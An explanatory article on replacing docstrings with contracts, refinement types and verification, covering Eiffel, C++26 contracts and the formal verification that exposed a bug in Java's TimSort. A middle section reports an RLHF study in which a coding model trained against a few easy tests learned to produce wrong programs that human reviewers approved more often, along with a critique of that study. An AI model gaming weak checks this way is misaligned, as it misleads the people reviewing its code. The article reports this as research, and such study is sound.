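# Replacing informal code documentation with machine-checked contracts, types and specifications

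## What a docstring claims and what a machine can check

Code documentation is the natural-language text that accompanies software, including manuals, comments beside single lines, and docstrings, which are short descriptions attached to functions. Programmers write docstrings to explain to other people, and now also to AI coding assistants, what a function does and how to use it. Deleting a docstring or replacing it with a false one does not change how the program behaves.

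Computer scientists have worked since the 1960s on a substitute for part of the docstring. The programmer writes a condition in a formal language instead of English, and a machine tests it while the program runs or proves it in advance. Contracts attach such conditions to functions. Refinement types build them into the types of variables, so that a variable can hold, for example, only integers that are valid positions in a given array. Verification languages such as Dafny combine a programming language with an automatic prover. All of these can replace part of a docstring, and how much depends on the kinds of sentences it contains.

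### One function, six sentences

The function find(a, key) searches an array a for a value key. Its docstring has six sentences:

```
find(a, key)
    Returns the position of key in the array, or -1 if key is absent.
    The array must be sorted.
    Takes logarithmic time.
    Unsafe while another thread writes to the array.
    Values are prices in cents.
    Exists because an older version overflowed on large arrays.
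```

The opening sentence describes the result. "The array must be sorted" is a requirement on the input, which the caller must meet. The sentence on logarithmic time is about running time. It means that doubling the length of the array adds only about one step to the search. The warning about threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, concerns what the rest of the program is doing while find runs. "Prices in cents" gives the numbers a meaning outside the computer. The last sentence records why the code was written.

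The first two kinds are called preconditions, which the caller must make true before a function runs, and postconditions, which the function must make true when it returns. An invariant is a condition that stays true at stated points, such as on each pass of a loop or between calls on an object. The preconditions, postconditions and invariants of a piece of code make up its contract.

Let n be the length of the array, let positions count from 0, and let r be the value that find returns. The first two sentences of the docstring then become:

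- Precondition: a[i] ≤ a[j] for all i and j with 0 ≤ i < j < n.
- Postcondition: either 0 ≤ r < n and a[r] = key, or r = −1 and a[i] ≠ key for every i from 0 to n − 1.

Anyone who writes these two lines has to settle questions that the English left open. "The position of key" implies that key occurs only once. If it occurs three times, the formula allows any of the three positions, and a caller who needs the first one needs a different formula. A version of find that overwrites a[0] with key and returns 0 also satisfies the postcondition on every non-empty array. To rule this out, the contract needs another clause saying that the array is unchanged, which a human reader of the docstring would have assumed.

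### Hoare triples

The usual notation for claims of this kind goes back to a 1969 paper by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. A Hoare triple has the form

{P} C {Q}

where P is a precondition, C is a piece of code and Q is a postcondition. It has two readings. Under partial correctness, the triple means that if P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Under total correctness, it means that if P holds before C runs, then C does finish, and Q holds afterwards.

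The difference matters more than it may seem to, because a program that runs forever is partially correct with respect to any postcondition whatever. A standard way to write find is binary search, which keeps two markers, lo and hi, around the part of the array where key might still be:

```
lo = 0
hi = n
while lo < hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:    lo = mid + 1
    elif a[mid] > key:  hi = mid
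    else:               return mid
return -1
```

The proof relies on the loop invariant that every element before position lo is smaller than key and every element from position hi onwards is larger. This is trivially true at the start, when lo is 0 and hi is n, because there are no elements in either range. Each pass preserves it. If a[mid] is smaller than key, so is everything before mid, because the array is sorted, and the code can safely move lo past mid. The same reasoning applies to hi when a[mid] is larger. When the loop ends with lo equal to hi, the two ranges cover the whole array, so key is absent and −1 is the right answer. If the function returns from inside the loop, it has just found that a[mid] equals key.

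So far this proves only partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the loop stops, which it must because hi − lo is a non-negative integer that gets smaller on every pass. If a programmer writes lo = mid instead of lo = mid + 1, the invariant still holds and the same proof of partial correctness still works. But on the array [5] with key 7, the loop runs forever, with lo staying at 0 and hi at 1.

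### Testing a condition and proving it

A runtime check is a test of a condition while the program runs. Many languages have an assert statement for the purpose, which stops the program if the condition is false. A programmer could put one at the top of find to test that the array is sorted, and another at the bottom to test the result. These checks are cheap to write and need no mathematics. They cover only the executions that occur: if no one ever calls the faulty version above with a key that is absent from the array and larger than its first element, no check will ever bring the fault to light. (Even then the check at the bottom would not fire, since the program never gets there.)

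Checks can also be slow to run. Binary search in an array of a million elements looks at no more than 20, but testing that the array is sorted means reading all million. Turning on that check enforces the second sentence of the docstring but makes the third false, because the function no longer runs in logarithmic time.

A proof adds no runtime overhead, and it covers every input that the precondition allows. But before the program runs, someone has to find the invariant, and every caller has to show that its array is sorted. A verifier is a program that tries to do this work automatically by turning the steps of the argument above into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and proving each one. Dafny does this for a contract much like the one given here.

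A program can crash despite a flawless proof if the proof makes wrong assumptions about how the machine runs it. The argument for find treated lo + hi as a whole number with no size limit. In a language with 32-bit integers, whose largest value is about 2.1 billion, the sum can exceed that limit once the array has more than about a billion elements, and it then wraps round to a negative number. The argument also assumed that nothing else changes the array while find runs. The docstring covers overflow in its sixth sentence and changes to the array in its fourth.

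### Why comments come to be false

The usual reason for going to this trouble, even over six sentences that a competent programmer can read in ten seconds, is that no tool fails when a comment is false. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) explains the problem in terms of feedback: compilers, automated tests and continuous integration (servers that rebuild and retest a project after each change) exercise the code constantly, so they catch drift in it quickly, while people update documentation by hand, when they get round to it. If a programmer changes `find` so that it returns n for a missing key, tests of the callers may well break within minutes, but none of the project's checks will report that the docstring is now wrong.

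In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to look for conflicts between 1,991 functions and their documentation. The functions came from 20 popular open-source projects, five each in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. Under ordinary prompts the model flagged more than 90% of them, in good part because it flagged details missing from the documentation, even though documentation is meant to leave out detail. Their tool, also called DocPrism, makes the model sort the conflicts it finds into documented behavior that the code does not implement, contradictions, and omissions, then discards the omissions. This reduced the share of flagged functions to 17%.

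The researchers read every flagged function and confirmed a real mismatch in 211 of them, or 11% of the sample. The other 126 flags were false alarms. The 11% is a lower bound because nobody read the functions the tool didn't flag. It also depends on human judgment, mostly that of a single reader per function. However, when two readers independently judged 200 of the flagged cases, their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.737, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

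One of their cases is a function in the TypeScript project Hoppscotch that is documented as returning the highest order index plus one but actually returns the highest order index. It is unclear from this alone whether the code or the comment is wrong. A postcondition would not have settled that either, but it would have failed the first time the line ran. Of the 352 separate mismatches that the researchers confirmed, 47% were behavioural contradictions like this one, and another 30% were documented features that the code lacked. Another 31 mismatches concerned the type of a parameter or return value, which an ordinary type declaration already remedies.

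*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) looks for mismatches between documentation and code by running the code. A language model writes tests from the documentation alone, and the tool runs them on the existing function. A test may fail because the documentation is wrong or because the model wrote a bad test, so the model also writes a new version of the function from the same documentation. The tool reports a mismatch only if at least one test fails on the existing version and passes on the new one, and no test does the reverse.

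To measure this, they needed documentation known to be wrong, so they read through 4,474 commits (recorded changes) in Java projects for cases where developers had corrected a description without touching the code. This gave them 71 functions with wrong documentation that they could still run, along with 814 whose documentation they took to be right. On an even mix of good and bad, 88% of the tool's reports were correct, but it found only 21% of the mismatches. When only one function in ten had false documentation, the share of correct reports fell to 39%. That second mix looks much closer to what a working programmer would meet, given DocPrism's floor of 11%. The tool also found 13 previously unknown mismatches in live projects, and developers have since fixed 10 of them. However, a clean result means little because, as the researchers point out, the test that would have exposed the fault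 may be missing.

The running example from Kiecker and colleagues is a text-matching function in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. According to its description, the function ignored case, but the code was case-sensitive. The fix changed one word. Kiecker and colleagues think someone had copied the description from a neighbouring function, in which case it was false from the start. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the whole problem. Neither study measures how many false comments were once true.

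The same thing is now happening to the standing instructions that developers keep in their projects for AI coding assistants. Treude and Baltes searched these instruction files in 356 repositories for names of functions, files and other code elements that had since disappeared, and found at least one in 23.0% of the repositories. The figure is rough because only 32 of the 50 hits they inspected by hand were genuine, and the method also misses references that developers added to the files later.

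Tools like these have to guess what the English means every time they run. With a contract, a person guesses once, when writing the condition down, and a machine can then check the code against it. This is the central argument for replacement, and it is a good one for sentences like the first two in the docstring of find. However, it doesn't show that the person who wrote the condition guessed correctly.

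### When one model writes the code and the prose

When the same person writes a function and its docstring, the two are not quite independent, but a reader who finds a mismatch at least knows that something is wrong. When a language model writes both, it can put the same misunderstanding into each, leaving no mismatch to find. Kiecker and colleagues saw this on a small scale with CASCADE. They traced its false alarms on the evenly mixed benchmark to cases where the documentation was vague and the model had made the same wrong assumption in the test and in the new code.

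*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about the subject, reports a common complaint that AI-written code is harder to review because it looks clean and idiomatic. One practitioner wrote that "plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones."

The experiment people most often cite for this worry is now an old one, from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people approve of. In the programming half of the study, they rewarded a small coding model with 7 billion parameters for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward stood in for human approval because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Ten students with Python experience then judged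 programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests.

After the model was trained, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more often correct. Among problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. They spent slightly longer on the later programs, so laziness does not explain the rise. Those programs were more tangled and tended to pass the few tests that a student would think of. This half of the experiment included no explanatory prose, so it is evidence about misleading code and only by extension about misleading docstrings.

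Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined its code and found that the training had cut inputs short. In the other half of the study, where the model answered questions about long stories, about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough of the story to determine the answer. When they repaired one of the two story experiments and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the sign of misleading behaviour they were looking for disappeared. In the programming half, roughly a third of the problem descriptions had also lost their endings, and a tight limit on program length may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

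Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment or any of the work with human judges. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming effect. Wen and colleagues reply there that truncation is common in practice and that they stand by their claim. It seems fair to treat the programming result as showing that a model trained against a weak check can become harder for people to judge, but not as a measure of what ordinary training does. Wen and colleagues also found that models they trained against the full measure of correctness misled people far less, which supports this narrower reading.

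*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and co-workers, 2026) reports a study in which 86 Python programmers were shown functions with postconditions written by a language model, some correct and some not. Overall, explanations in English did not help the programmers tell which postconditions were correct. Poor explanations led to worse judgments than good ones, and left people more confident than no explanation did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). Asking the model to explain what it wrote is therefore not a reliable remedy. Formal notation does not remove the difficulty either, since the postconditions these programmers misjudged were themselves formal.

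A team that wants to replace the docstring of `find` therefore needs to know which of its six sentences can become conditions that a machine tests or proves. It also needs to know what those checks assume, from the size of an integer to the correctness of the verifier, and what a person must still read, including the conditions, before trusting the code.

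## Eiffel: contracts that serve as the documentation

Eiffel is a programming language that Bertrand Meyer designed in the mid-1980s. An Eiffel function's contract is part of its source code, and a tool generates the documentation from that code. Meyer called the method design by contract.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains the idea with a courier in Paris. The sender must hand over a parcel of no more than 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must then deliver it within four hours. The sender has no other obligations, and the courier does not have to deliver a 10 kg parcel. In software, the sender is the calling code and the courier is the routine, Eiffel's word for a function or procedure.

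### A bounded stack

A bounded stack is a pile of items with a maximum height, in which the last item to go on is the first to come off. The routine that adds an item is put. The relevant parts of an Eiffel class for such stacks might look like this:

```
class BOUNDED_STACK [G]
feature
    put (x: G)
            -- Push `x' on top.
        require
            not full
        do
            count := count + 1
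            storage [count] := x
        ensure
            count = old count + 1
            item = x
        end

feature {NONE}
    storage: ARRAY [G]

invariant
    0 <= count
    count <= capacity
    full = (count = capacity)
    storage.count = capacity
end
```

G stands for the type of item the stack holds, and two dashes begin a comment. The parts left out define count (the number of items), capacity (the most the stack can hold), full, and item, which returns the top item. An array named storage holds the items, and {NONE} hides it from code outside the class.

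The precondition follows `require` and the postcondition follows `ensure`. `old count` is the value of `count` on entry, so `count = old count + 1` means that `put` increases the number of items by one. The class invariant at the bottom applies to every stack. It must hold after a stack is created and whenever a routine that outside code can call finishes, but it may fail temporarily in between.

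Suppose a stack with capacity 3 holds two items. A call to put meets the precondition, the body raises count to 3 and stores x in the third slot, and the postcondition and invariant both hold. A second call fails the precondition, which Meyer blames on the caller. If the body didn't raise count, the postcondition would fail and the bug would be in put. Eiffel Software, the company behind the main Eiffel tools, also counts a broken invariant as a bug in the routine. Contracts apply only between pieces of software, so the program has to use an ordinary if statement to handle a user typing in a negative number.

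Meyer's rule is that a condition belongs either in the require clause or in an if statement inside the routine, never in both. This contradicts defensive programming, the common advice that every routine should check its own inputs even when the caller has already done so. Meyer objects that redundant checks add code, and more code means more places for bugs. He also points out that someone writing a general-purpose stack can't know what a program should do when it tries to take an item from an empty stack. Only the programmer writing the calling code knows that. The drawback of the rule is that, with contract checking switched off, nothing in put stops a fourth item from going into a three-slot array, so programmers who call put have to read its precondition.

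### Subclasses and subcontractors

Object-oriented programs often define one class as a variant of another. The variant inherits the original's routines and may redefine them. Code written for a BOUNDED_STACK can then receive a variant its author didn't know about, and the program will run the variant's version of put. Meyer compares this to subcontracting, where the subcontractor may do more than the original contract promised, but not less. A redefined routine may therefore weaken the precondition to accept more calls, or strengthen the postcondition to guarantee more, but it may not strengthen the precondition or weaken the postcondition.

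Eiffel builds this rule into its syntax. A redefined routine must use `require else` in place of `require`, and `ensure then` in place of `ensure`. `require else` joins the new condition to the old precondition with "or", and `ensure then` joins the new condition to the old postcondition with "and". A stricter condition after `require else` has no effect, because any call that meets the original precondition still passes. Subclasses also inherit every clause of the invariant and may add their own.

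A stack that grows when full could redefine put with "require else True", which accepts every call. The inherited invariant still requires count to stay within capacity, so the new put must raise capacity before adding an item to a full stack. Under the rule as Meyer gives it, a stack that discards its oldest item to make room could not use this redefinition, because calling put on a full stack would leave count unchanged and violate the original postcondition.

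### What the contract view prints

EiffelStudio, the company's programming environment, prints the documentation of a class in what it now calls the contract view and used to call the short form. As Eiffel Software's *Viewing Classes* describes it, this view drops the bodies of routines and everything hidden from outside code. It keeps the names, arguments, result types, contracts and header comments, but leaves out any contract clause that mentions a hidden feature, since a caller could do nothing with it. For the part of the stack shown above, these rules give:

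```
class BOUNDED_STACK [G]
feature
    put (x: G)
            -- Push `x' on top.
        require
            not full
        ensure
            count = old count + 1
            item = x
        end

invariant
    0 <= count
    count <= capacity
    full = (count = capacity)
end
```

The contract view omits the array and the clause about its size, so it would stay the same if a programmer replaced the array with a linked list. A second view, called Interface, adds inherited routines and their contracts. This is useful for a class like Eiffel's LIST, because most of what a reader needs to know about it comes from its ancestors and would be missing from the plain contract view.

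Both views include the header comment. Style rules on a York University site require one for every routine. It should be terse, name every argument, and avoid repeating what the contract view already shows. Gobosoft's *Programming Style*, the rules for a long-standing set of Eiffel libraries, describes assertions as useful documentation "in addition to the header comments". The comment adds an explanation of the routine's purpose, in ordinary words, to the exact conditions given in the contract.

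If find were an Eiffel routine, the sentences about cents and the old overflow bug would go in its header comment.

### How this documentation can still be wrong

Meyer argues that the method removes the need to maintain documentation separately, because a tool extracts it from the code. This prevents the common fault of a printed contract that differs from the one in the source, but the routine can still behave differently from its contract.

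Suppose a programmer changes put so that it ignores an item that is already on top of the stack. The postcondition count = old count + 1 is then false whenever someone pushes the same item twice in a row. A runtime check will reveal this only if such a call happens while postcondition checks are on. Meyer lists five levels of checking: none, preconditions only, preconditions and postconditions, those plus class invariants, and everything. The default is preconditions only, which he explains by saying that a published library is probably correct already, while the new code calling it probably is not. That makes sense for finding bugs, but it leaves the postconditions, which document results, unchecked by default. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* describes assertions with all checking off as "a form of standardized comments".

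Even with every check on, the contract for put doesn't catch a version that copies x into every slot of the array. That version raises count by one, leaves x on top and respects the invariant, but it destroys everything else on the stack. No clause of the contract covers the older items, and only the phrase "on top" in the header comment hints that they should still be there.

A programmer could add a clause saying that the older items are unchanged, but the program would have to copy those items before each push to check it, which would make a fast operation slow on a large stack. The international standard for Eiffel includes a shorter notation, "ensure only", for listing what a routine may change. EiffelStudio doesn't support it, according to Eiffel Software's comparison with the standard.

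A contract can also be wrong from the day it is written. *Building bug-free O-O software* uses the example of a table with limited room. According to its English text, the caller must make sure that the table is not full. The Eiffel precondition printed below is `count <= capacity`, but it should be `count < capacity`. The printed version is true of every table, including a full one, because the class invariant contains the same line. A caller may therefore add an item to a full table, and `put` then has to raise `count` by one without exceeding `capacity`, which is impossible. The checks would report a fault in `put`, although according to the English the mistake is the caller's. The short form, printed a few paragraphs later as a model of good documentation, repeats the error.

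Meyer himself raises two further problems. First, Eiffel conditions can call functions, and if a function changes something as it runs, the program behaves differently depending on whether the checks are on. Second, in a program that does several things at once, a caller may test that a queue is not full and then add an item. If another part of the program has filled the queue in between, the caller breaks the precondition despite having checked it. The fourth sentence of find's docstring describes much the same danger, and an ordinary require clause does not prevent it.

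### Contracts in 21 projects

These are arguments about what could go wrong. The main source of evidence on what programmers do with contracts is *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012), which Meyer co-wrote. It covers the full history of 21 open-source projects that use contracts: eight in Eiffel, seven in C# and six in Java with JML, a language for writing contracts inside Java comments. The latest versions total about 830,000 lines, and the histories more than 7,700 revisions.

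Every project had to have contracts on at least 5% of its elements, so the study shows how people who have already chosen contracts use them. Of 44 projects that officially used JML, only six had enough contracts and enough history to qualify. Several of the 21 projects in the study are tools for testing or verifying programs, including Dafny.

In 14 of the projects, an average of at least 35% of public routines had a precondition or postcondition, and in seven of those at least 50% did. Only three projects had 15% or less. These shares were mostly stable over time, except during early design work, large merges and redesigns. In three projects (AutoTest, Boogie and Dafny), the share fell as the code grew. Estler and colleagues suggest that one cause may be a mild "specification fatigue".

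The researchers also compared how often programmers changed a routine's body alone with how often they changed its contract too. Changing the body alone was more common in all 21 projects, but that comparison included routines with no contract to change. Without those routines, the difference was still statistically significant, but the effect size fell from large to medium.

When contracts stay the same while the code changes, they may be good or they may be out of date. Estler and colleagues argue that they can't be badly out of date, because these projects are in active use and a contract that contradicted the code would soon cause runtime errors. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the contracts matched the code, and the argument depends on people running the code with contract checking turned on.

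It also matters that most of the contracts specify very little. The most common condition by far is that a reference is not null, meaning that it points to an actual object. Such checks appeared in 88–100% of preconditions in the Java projects (with one exception), 80–96% in C# and 36–93% in Eiffel. Such a condition will survive almost any rewrite of the routine. Conditions about "every element", which the contract for find needs in both its lines, were practically absent from preconditions and postconditions, though the count would probably miss any that programmers had put inside a function such as is_sorted. The word old appeared in up to 39% of postconditions in some Eiffel projects, but in 3% at most in Java and hardly ever in C#.

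So contracts can stay in a large code base for years without obviously deteriorating. The study is much weaker evidence that they can replace a full description of what a routine does.

### Contracts in C++26

C++, a far more widely used language than Eiffel, is now getting contracts of its own. C++26, the new version of its standard, lets programmers attach pre and post conditions to a function's declaration, where callers can see them, and put contract_assert statements inside the body. The contract for find could be written as follows, with r as the name for the result:

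```
int find(const vector<int>& a, const int key)
    pre  (ranges::is_sorted(a))
    post (r : r == -1 ? !ranges::contains(a, key)
                      : 0 <= r && r < ssize(a) && a[r] == key);
```

The first `const` partly protects the array from changes, because the compiler rejects ordinary writes to it in `find`.

When a condition is false, the result depends on which of four evaluation modes is in use. Two of them call a violation handler, a function that the programmer can supply, for example to log the failure.

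| Mode | Is the condition checked? | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| ignore | No | The program carries on |
| observe | Yes | The handler runs and the program carries on |
| enforce | Yes | The handler runs and the program stops, unless the handler throws an exception |
| quick-enforce | Yes | The program stops at once |

The standard leaves the choice of mode to the compiler and its settings. A programmer who reads the declaration of find therefore can't tell from the source code whether anything will check it.

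This was one of the main objections to the feature. Romania's national standards body complained that enforcement was unreliable. In response, *Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable* (2025), by Darius Neațu, Herb Sutter and three others, proposed several options. One was to add "hardened" forms of pre, post and contract_assert that a compiler could never ignore. Another was to remove the ignore mode altogether, which would send programmers who want checks they can compile away back to the older assert macros.

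In *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, Neațu (2026) reported in early March that none of the proposals for stronger enforcement had reached consensus. He asked the committee to consider postponing the whole feature, citing more than 20 comments from national bodies and a series of critical papers, including one titled "Contracts make C++ less safe – full stop!". He also argued that programmers could easily misunderstand what a contract does when it fails. The committee had postponed a major feature before, when it removed concepts from the draft of C++11 and later adopted a refined form in C++20.

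Supporters see the choice of modes as an advantage. *How C++26 Contracts Improve Correctness Without Sacrificing Performance*, published by the trading firm Citadel Securities, praises the freedom to change how checks behave without touching the source code. A team could enforce every contract during testing and ignore the slow ones in production. On delay, Sutter (2026) replies in *C++26 is done!* that the committee reviewed the objections again at three successive meetings and fixed a couple of design faults as a result. The committee first adopted contracts in February 2025 by 100 votes to 14, with 12 abstentions. In March 2026 it approved the finished standard, including contracts, by 114 to 12, with 3 abstentions. Sutter says the opposition was mainly about contracts.

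The votes show that most of the committee wanted contracts in the standard, but the complaint that a compiler may ignore contracts remains unresolved. The committee added no features at that last meeting, so C++26 has no form of contract that is always enforced.

After the March vote, C++26 still had to pass an international ballot before publication. GCC, one of the main C++ compilers, has supported contracts since version 16.1, released on April 30, 2026. According to wrocpp (2026), a C++ user group, once the programmer turns contracts on, GCC enforces them by default, and a single compiler option makes it ignore them all. The group found support in Clang only in an experimental version, and none in Microsoft's compiler.

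C++26 also has no counterpart to Eiffel's inheritance rules, because it doesn't allow `pre` and `post` contracts on virtual functions, which a subclass can redefine. The committee added support for such contracts to the C++29 draft in June (Sutter, 2026, *Trip report*).

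## Java's sorting routine: a comment that was false

Most of the contracts that Estler and colleagues counted did little more than rule out null references. The routine that sorts arrays of objects in Java's standard library relied on a much more demanding condition, which its programmers had written only as a comment. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) turned that comment into contracts, tried to prove them, and found that the comment was false and that the routine could crash as a result.

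### Runs and the two inequalities

The routine is called TimSort. Tim Peters designed it for Python in 2002, and Java later adopted it. It takes advantage of runs, which are stretches of data that are already in order and are common in real data. TimSort works through the array from left to right, finding runs and reversing any that descend. If a run is too short, it sorts the next few elements into it, so that every run except possibly the last has at least 16 elements. It also merges neighbouring runs as it goes, until a single sorted run remains.

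The order of the merges matters for speed, because merging works best on runs of similar length. TimSort therefore keeps the lengths of the waiting runs on a stack. Each new run goes on top, and a method called mergeCollapse then merges runs near the top until the lengths satisfy two inequalities. If A, B and C are the lengths of three neighbouring runs, with C nearest the top, the inequalities are:

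- A > B + C
- B > C

According to the comment above mergeCollapse, the method merges runs "until the stack invariants are reestablished", and the inequalities hold throughout the stack each time a new run arrives. But the code checked only the top three runs.

De Gouw and colleagues give an example with four waiting runs of lengths 120, 80, 25 and 20, from bottom to top. These satisfy both inequalities. A new run of length 30 then arrives:

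120, 80, 25, 20, 30

Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, something has to merge, and since 25 is also less than 30, the method merges the 25 with the 20:

120, 80, 45, 30

It checks the top three runs again and stops, because 80 > 45 + 30 and 45 > 30. But 120 is not greater than 80 + 45. The merge changed a length in the bottom run's inequality, and the method did not recheck that run.

### From a false comment to a crash

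TimSort can still sort an array correctly after this happens, but the stack may outgrow the memory set aside for it. TimSort stores the run lengths in an array, runLen, whose size it fixes at the start. Java's programmers calculated that size assuming that the inequalities always hold.

If these conditions hold, the run lengths grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers from the top of the stack down, which keeps the number of waiting runs small. The shortest four lengths that satisfy the conditions are 52, 34, 17 and 16, which add up to 119. A fifth run can therefore join the stack only if the array has at least 120 elements. Java's code reserved 5 stack places for arrays shorter than 120 elements, 10 for those shorter than 1,542, 24 for those shorter than 119,151, and 40 for anything longer.

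When the inequalities fail, the runs can be shorter and more of them can accumulate on the stack. The researchers worked out how to build the worst input of a given length. With 67,108,864 elements, that input needs 41 places on the stack, but the array holds only 40 lengths, so the program crashes when it tries to store the 41st. This is the smallest failing input they report for that version of Java. A failing input must also contain runs of very particular lengths, so ordinary use and ordinary testing are very unlikely to produce one. OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, added a regression test with an array of this size, and the test ran out of memory in one configuration.

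Someone had diagnosed the problem earlier without a verifier. OpenJDK's *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, a bug report against Java 7, explains that mergeCollapse does not preserve the invariant and proposes adding the missing check. It also warns that an attacker could use the fault to crash a service. As an alternative, the report suggests a bigger array, but adds that "it is not easy to prove how much space would suffice". The maintainers chose the bigger array, raising one of the sizes from 19 to 24, and marked the bug as fixed. The verification team later showed that this repair had failed.

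The fault was in Peters's original Python code, so it was about 13 years old when the team publicized it in February 2015. It was also in Android, the search library Apache Lucene and a Haskell version. *TimSort algorithm is incorrect* (acehreli, 2015) reported it in the standard library of the language D. Android had not yet copied Java's change from 19 to 24, so an array of only 65,536 elements could crash its sorting routine.

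### Rewriting the comment in JML

De Gouw and colleagues wrote their contracts in JML, the Java Modeling Language. They first defined a condition, elemInv(runLen, i, 16), which is true if run i is longer than the next two runs together, longer than the next run, and at least 16 elements long. The central part of the postcondition for mergeCollapse is then:

```
ensures
    (\forall int i; 0 <= i && i < stackSize-2;
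        elemInv(runLen, i, 16))
    && elemBiggerThanNext(runLen, stackSize-2)
```

The first clause applies the condition to every run except the top two. The second requires the run just below the top to be longer than the top one.

A natural next step would be to make this the class invariant, but the method that adds a run, pushRun, can break it. So can a merge, until later merges repair the damage. Eiffel would tolerate such temporary failures, but the researchers chose a class invariant that every method preserves, including private ones, which meant exempting the top four runs from the full condition. These are some of its clauses, where a is the array to be sorted and ==> means "implies":

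```
invariant
    (a.length >= 119151 ==> runLen.length == 39)
    && 0 <= stackSize && stackSize <= runLen.length
    && (\forall int i; 0 <= i && i < stackSize-4;
            elemInv(runLen, i, 16))
    && elemBiggerThanNext(runLen, stackSize-4)
```

Other clauses give weaker conditions for the exempt runs. The first line states how much space the stack has, so a proof now has to connect the size of runLen with the inequalities that are supposed to justify it. (If the inequalities hold, 39 places are enough, one fewer than Java used.)

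### What KeY had to prove

KeY is a verifier for Java that searches for proofs automatically and lets a person take over when the search gets stuck. For each method m, it had to prove a formula of this form:

(pre ∧ inv) → ⟨m⟩ (post ∧ inv)

This is equivalent to a Hoare triple under total correctness, with the class invariant, inv, added to both the precondition and the postcondition by ∧ ("and"). The method must also finish without throwing an exception. KeY runs the code on symbols instead of actual values, and when one method calls another, KeY uses the called method's contract instead of its body.

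On the original mergeCollapse, KeY could not prove this inequality:

runLen[stackSize−4] > runLen[stackSize−3] + runLen[stackSize−2]

For the stack 120, 80, 45, 30, this is the false claim that 120 > 80 + 45. The failed proof therefore identified the missing check. It also helped show where in the code the check belonged, because KeY's proofs follow the paths the program can take.

The corrected method adds the check on the fifth line below:

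```
private void mergeCollapse() {
    while (stackSize > 1) {
        int n = stackSize - 2;
        if (n >= 1 && runLen[n-1] <= runLen[n] + runLen[n+1]
         || n >= 2 && runLen[n-2] <= runLen[n-1] + runLen[n]) {
            if (runLen[n-1] < runLen[n+1])
                n--;
        } else if (runLen[n] > runLen[n+1]) {
            break;
        }
        mergeAt(n);
    }
}
```

Given 120, 80, 45, 30, this version detects that 120 is too small and merges the top two runs, leaving 120, 80, 75. That stack also breaks the first inequality, so the method keeps merging until a single run of 275 remains. Checking four runs is enough because a merge can change only the top two lengths on the new stack, and no run below the fourth is checked against those.

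The most important proof obligation was that pushRun never starts with a full stack. For arrays shorter than 120 elements, the proof uses the sum given earlier. If all four places that the corrected version needs were full, the waiting runs would contain at least 119 elements, and a new run would bring the total to at least 120, more than the array holds.

### What the proof leaves out

The researchers proved that the corrected TimSort always finishes and throws no exception. The proof excludes a branch they had commented out, which deliberately throws an exception if the caller supplies an inconsistent rule for comparing elements.

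The team did not prove that TimSort sorts. The postcondition they gave the main sort method is `true`, so a version that returned immediately and left the array unchanged would satisfy it. They had planned to prove that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input, but set this aside after finding the bug. So although the conditions on runLen are detailed, the specification of the method that programmers actually call is very weak, and programmers still need its ordinary documentation to learn that it sorts.

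Those inner contracts were reusable. Android's developers corrected mergeCollapse by putting the extra check in a different place. The team proved that version correct against the same contract, changing only part of the loop invariant.

### Java's second repair

De Gouw and colleagues proposed either adding the check to mergeCollapse, which they preferred and had proved correct, or making runLen bigger. Python, Android, Lucene and the Haskell project corrected the method. OpenJDK instead made the array bigger again, increasing its largest size from 40 to 49.

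The maintainers discussed this in *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on arrays longer than 1073741824* (Priima, 2015), a mailing list thread about the change proposed by Lev Priima, an Oracle engineer. One reviewer asked whether Priima had considered restoring the invariant. Another asked where 49 came from and how anyone knew it was big enough. Priima replied that the researchers had mentioned 49 as a possible solution and that a test on an array of 2,147,483,644 elements had passed. He had looked at their work only briefly, "w/o evaluating formal proof".

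The formal proof covered only the corrected method, so it would not have helped with 49 anyway. The researchers had derived that figure by hand in a separate analysis, which relied on a lemma that two neighbouring runs on the stack cannot both break the first inequality.

That lemma is false, as Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*. They found a sequence of runs that leaves Java's version with this stack:

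109, 83, 56, 28, 27

Here 109 is less than 83 + 56, and 83 is less than 56 + 28. They used the same weakness to build an input that needs 50 places, and it crashed Java's sort again. They also worked out that 86 places would be enough for any array Java can hold, but agreed with the earlier team that correcting the method was better. OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort*, which contains their report, lists the bug as fixed in versions 11.0.1 and 12.

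Auger and colleagues count three consecutive mistakes about the height of the stack in Java's sorting routine. The first size relied on an unchecked comment, the second was larger but had no proof that it was large enough, and the third relied on a faulty hand proof. The machine-checked correction was already available when the maintainers chose the third size.

### What it cost

Finding the error took much less work than proving the correction. The researchers report that they discovered the invariant fails in an afternoon, by writing a precise specification. Specifying and proving every method except mergeLo and mergeHi, which carry out the merges, then took about three person-months. They spent much of that time revising specifications after failed attempts to prove them.

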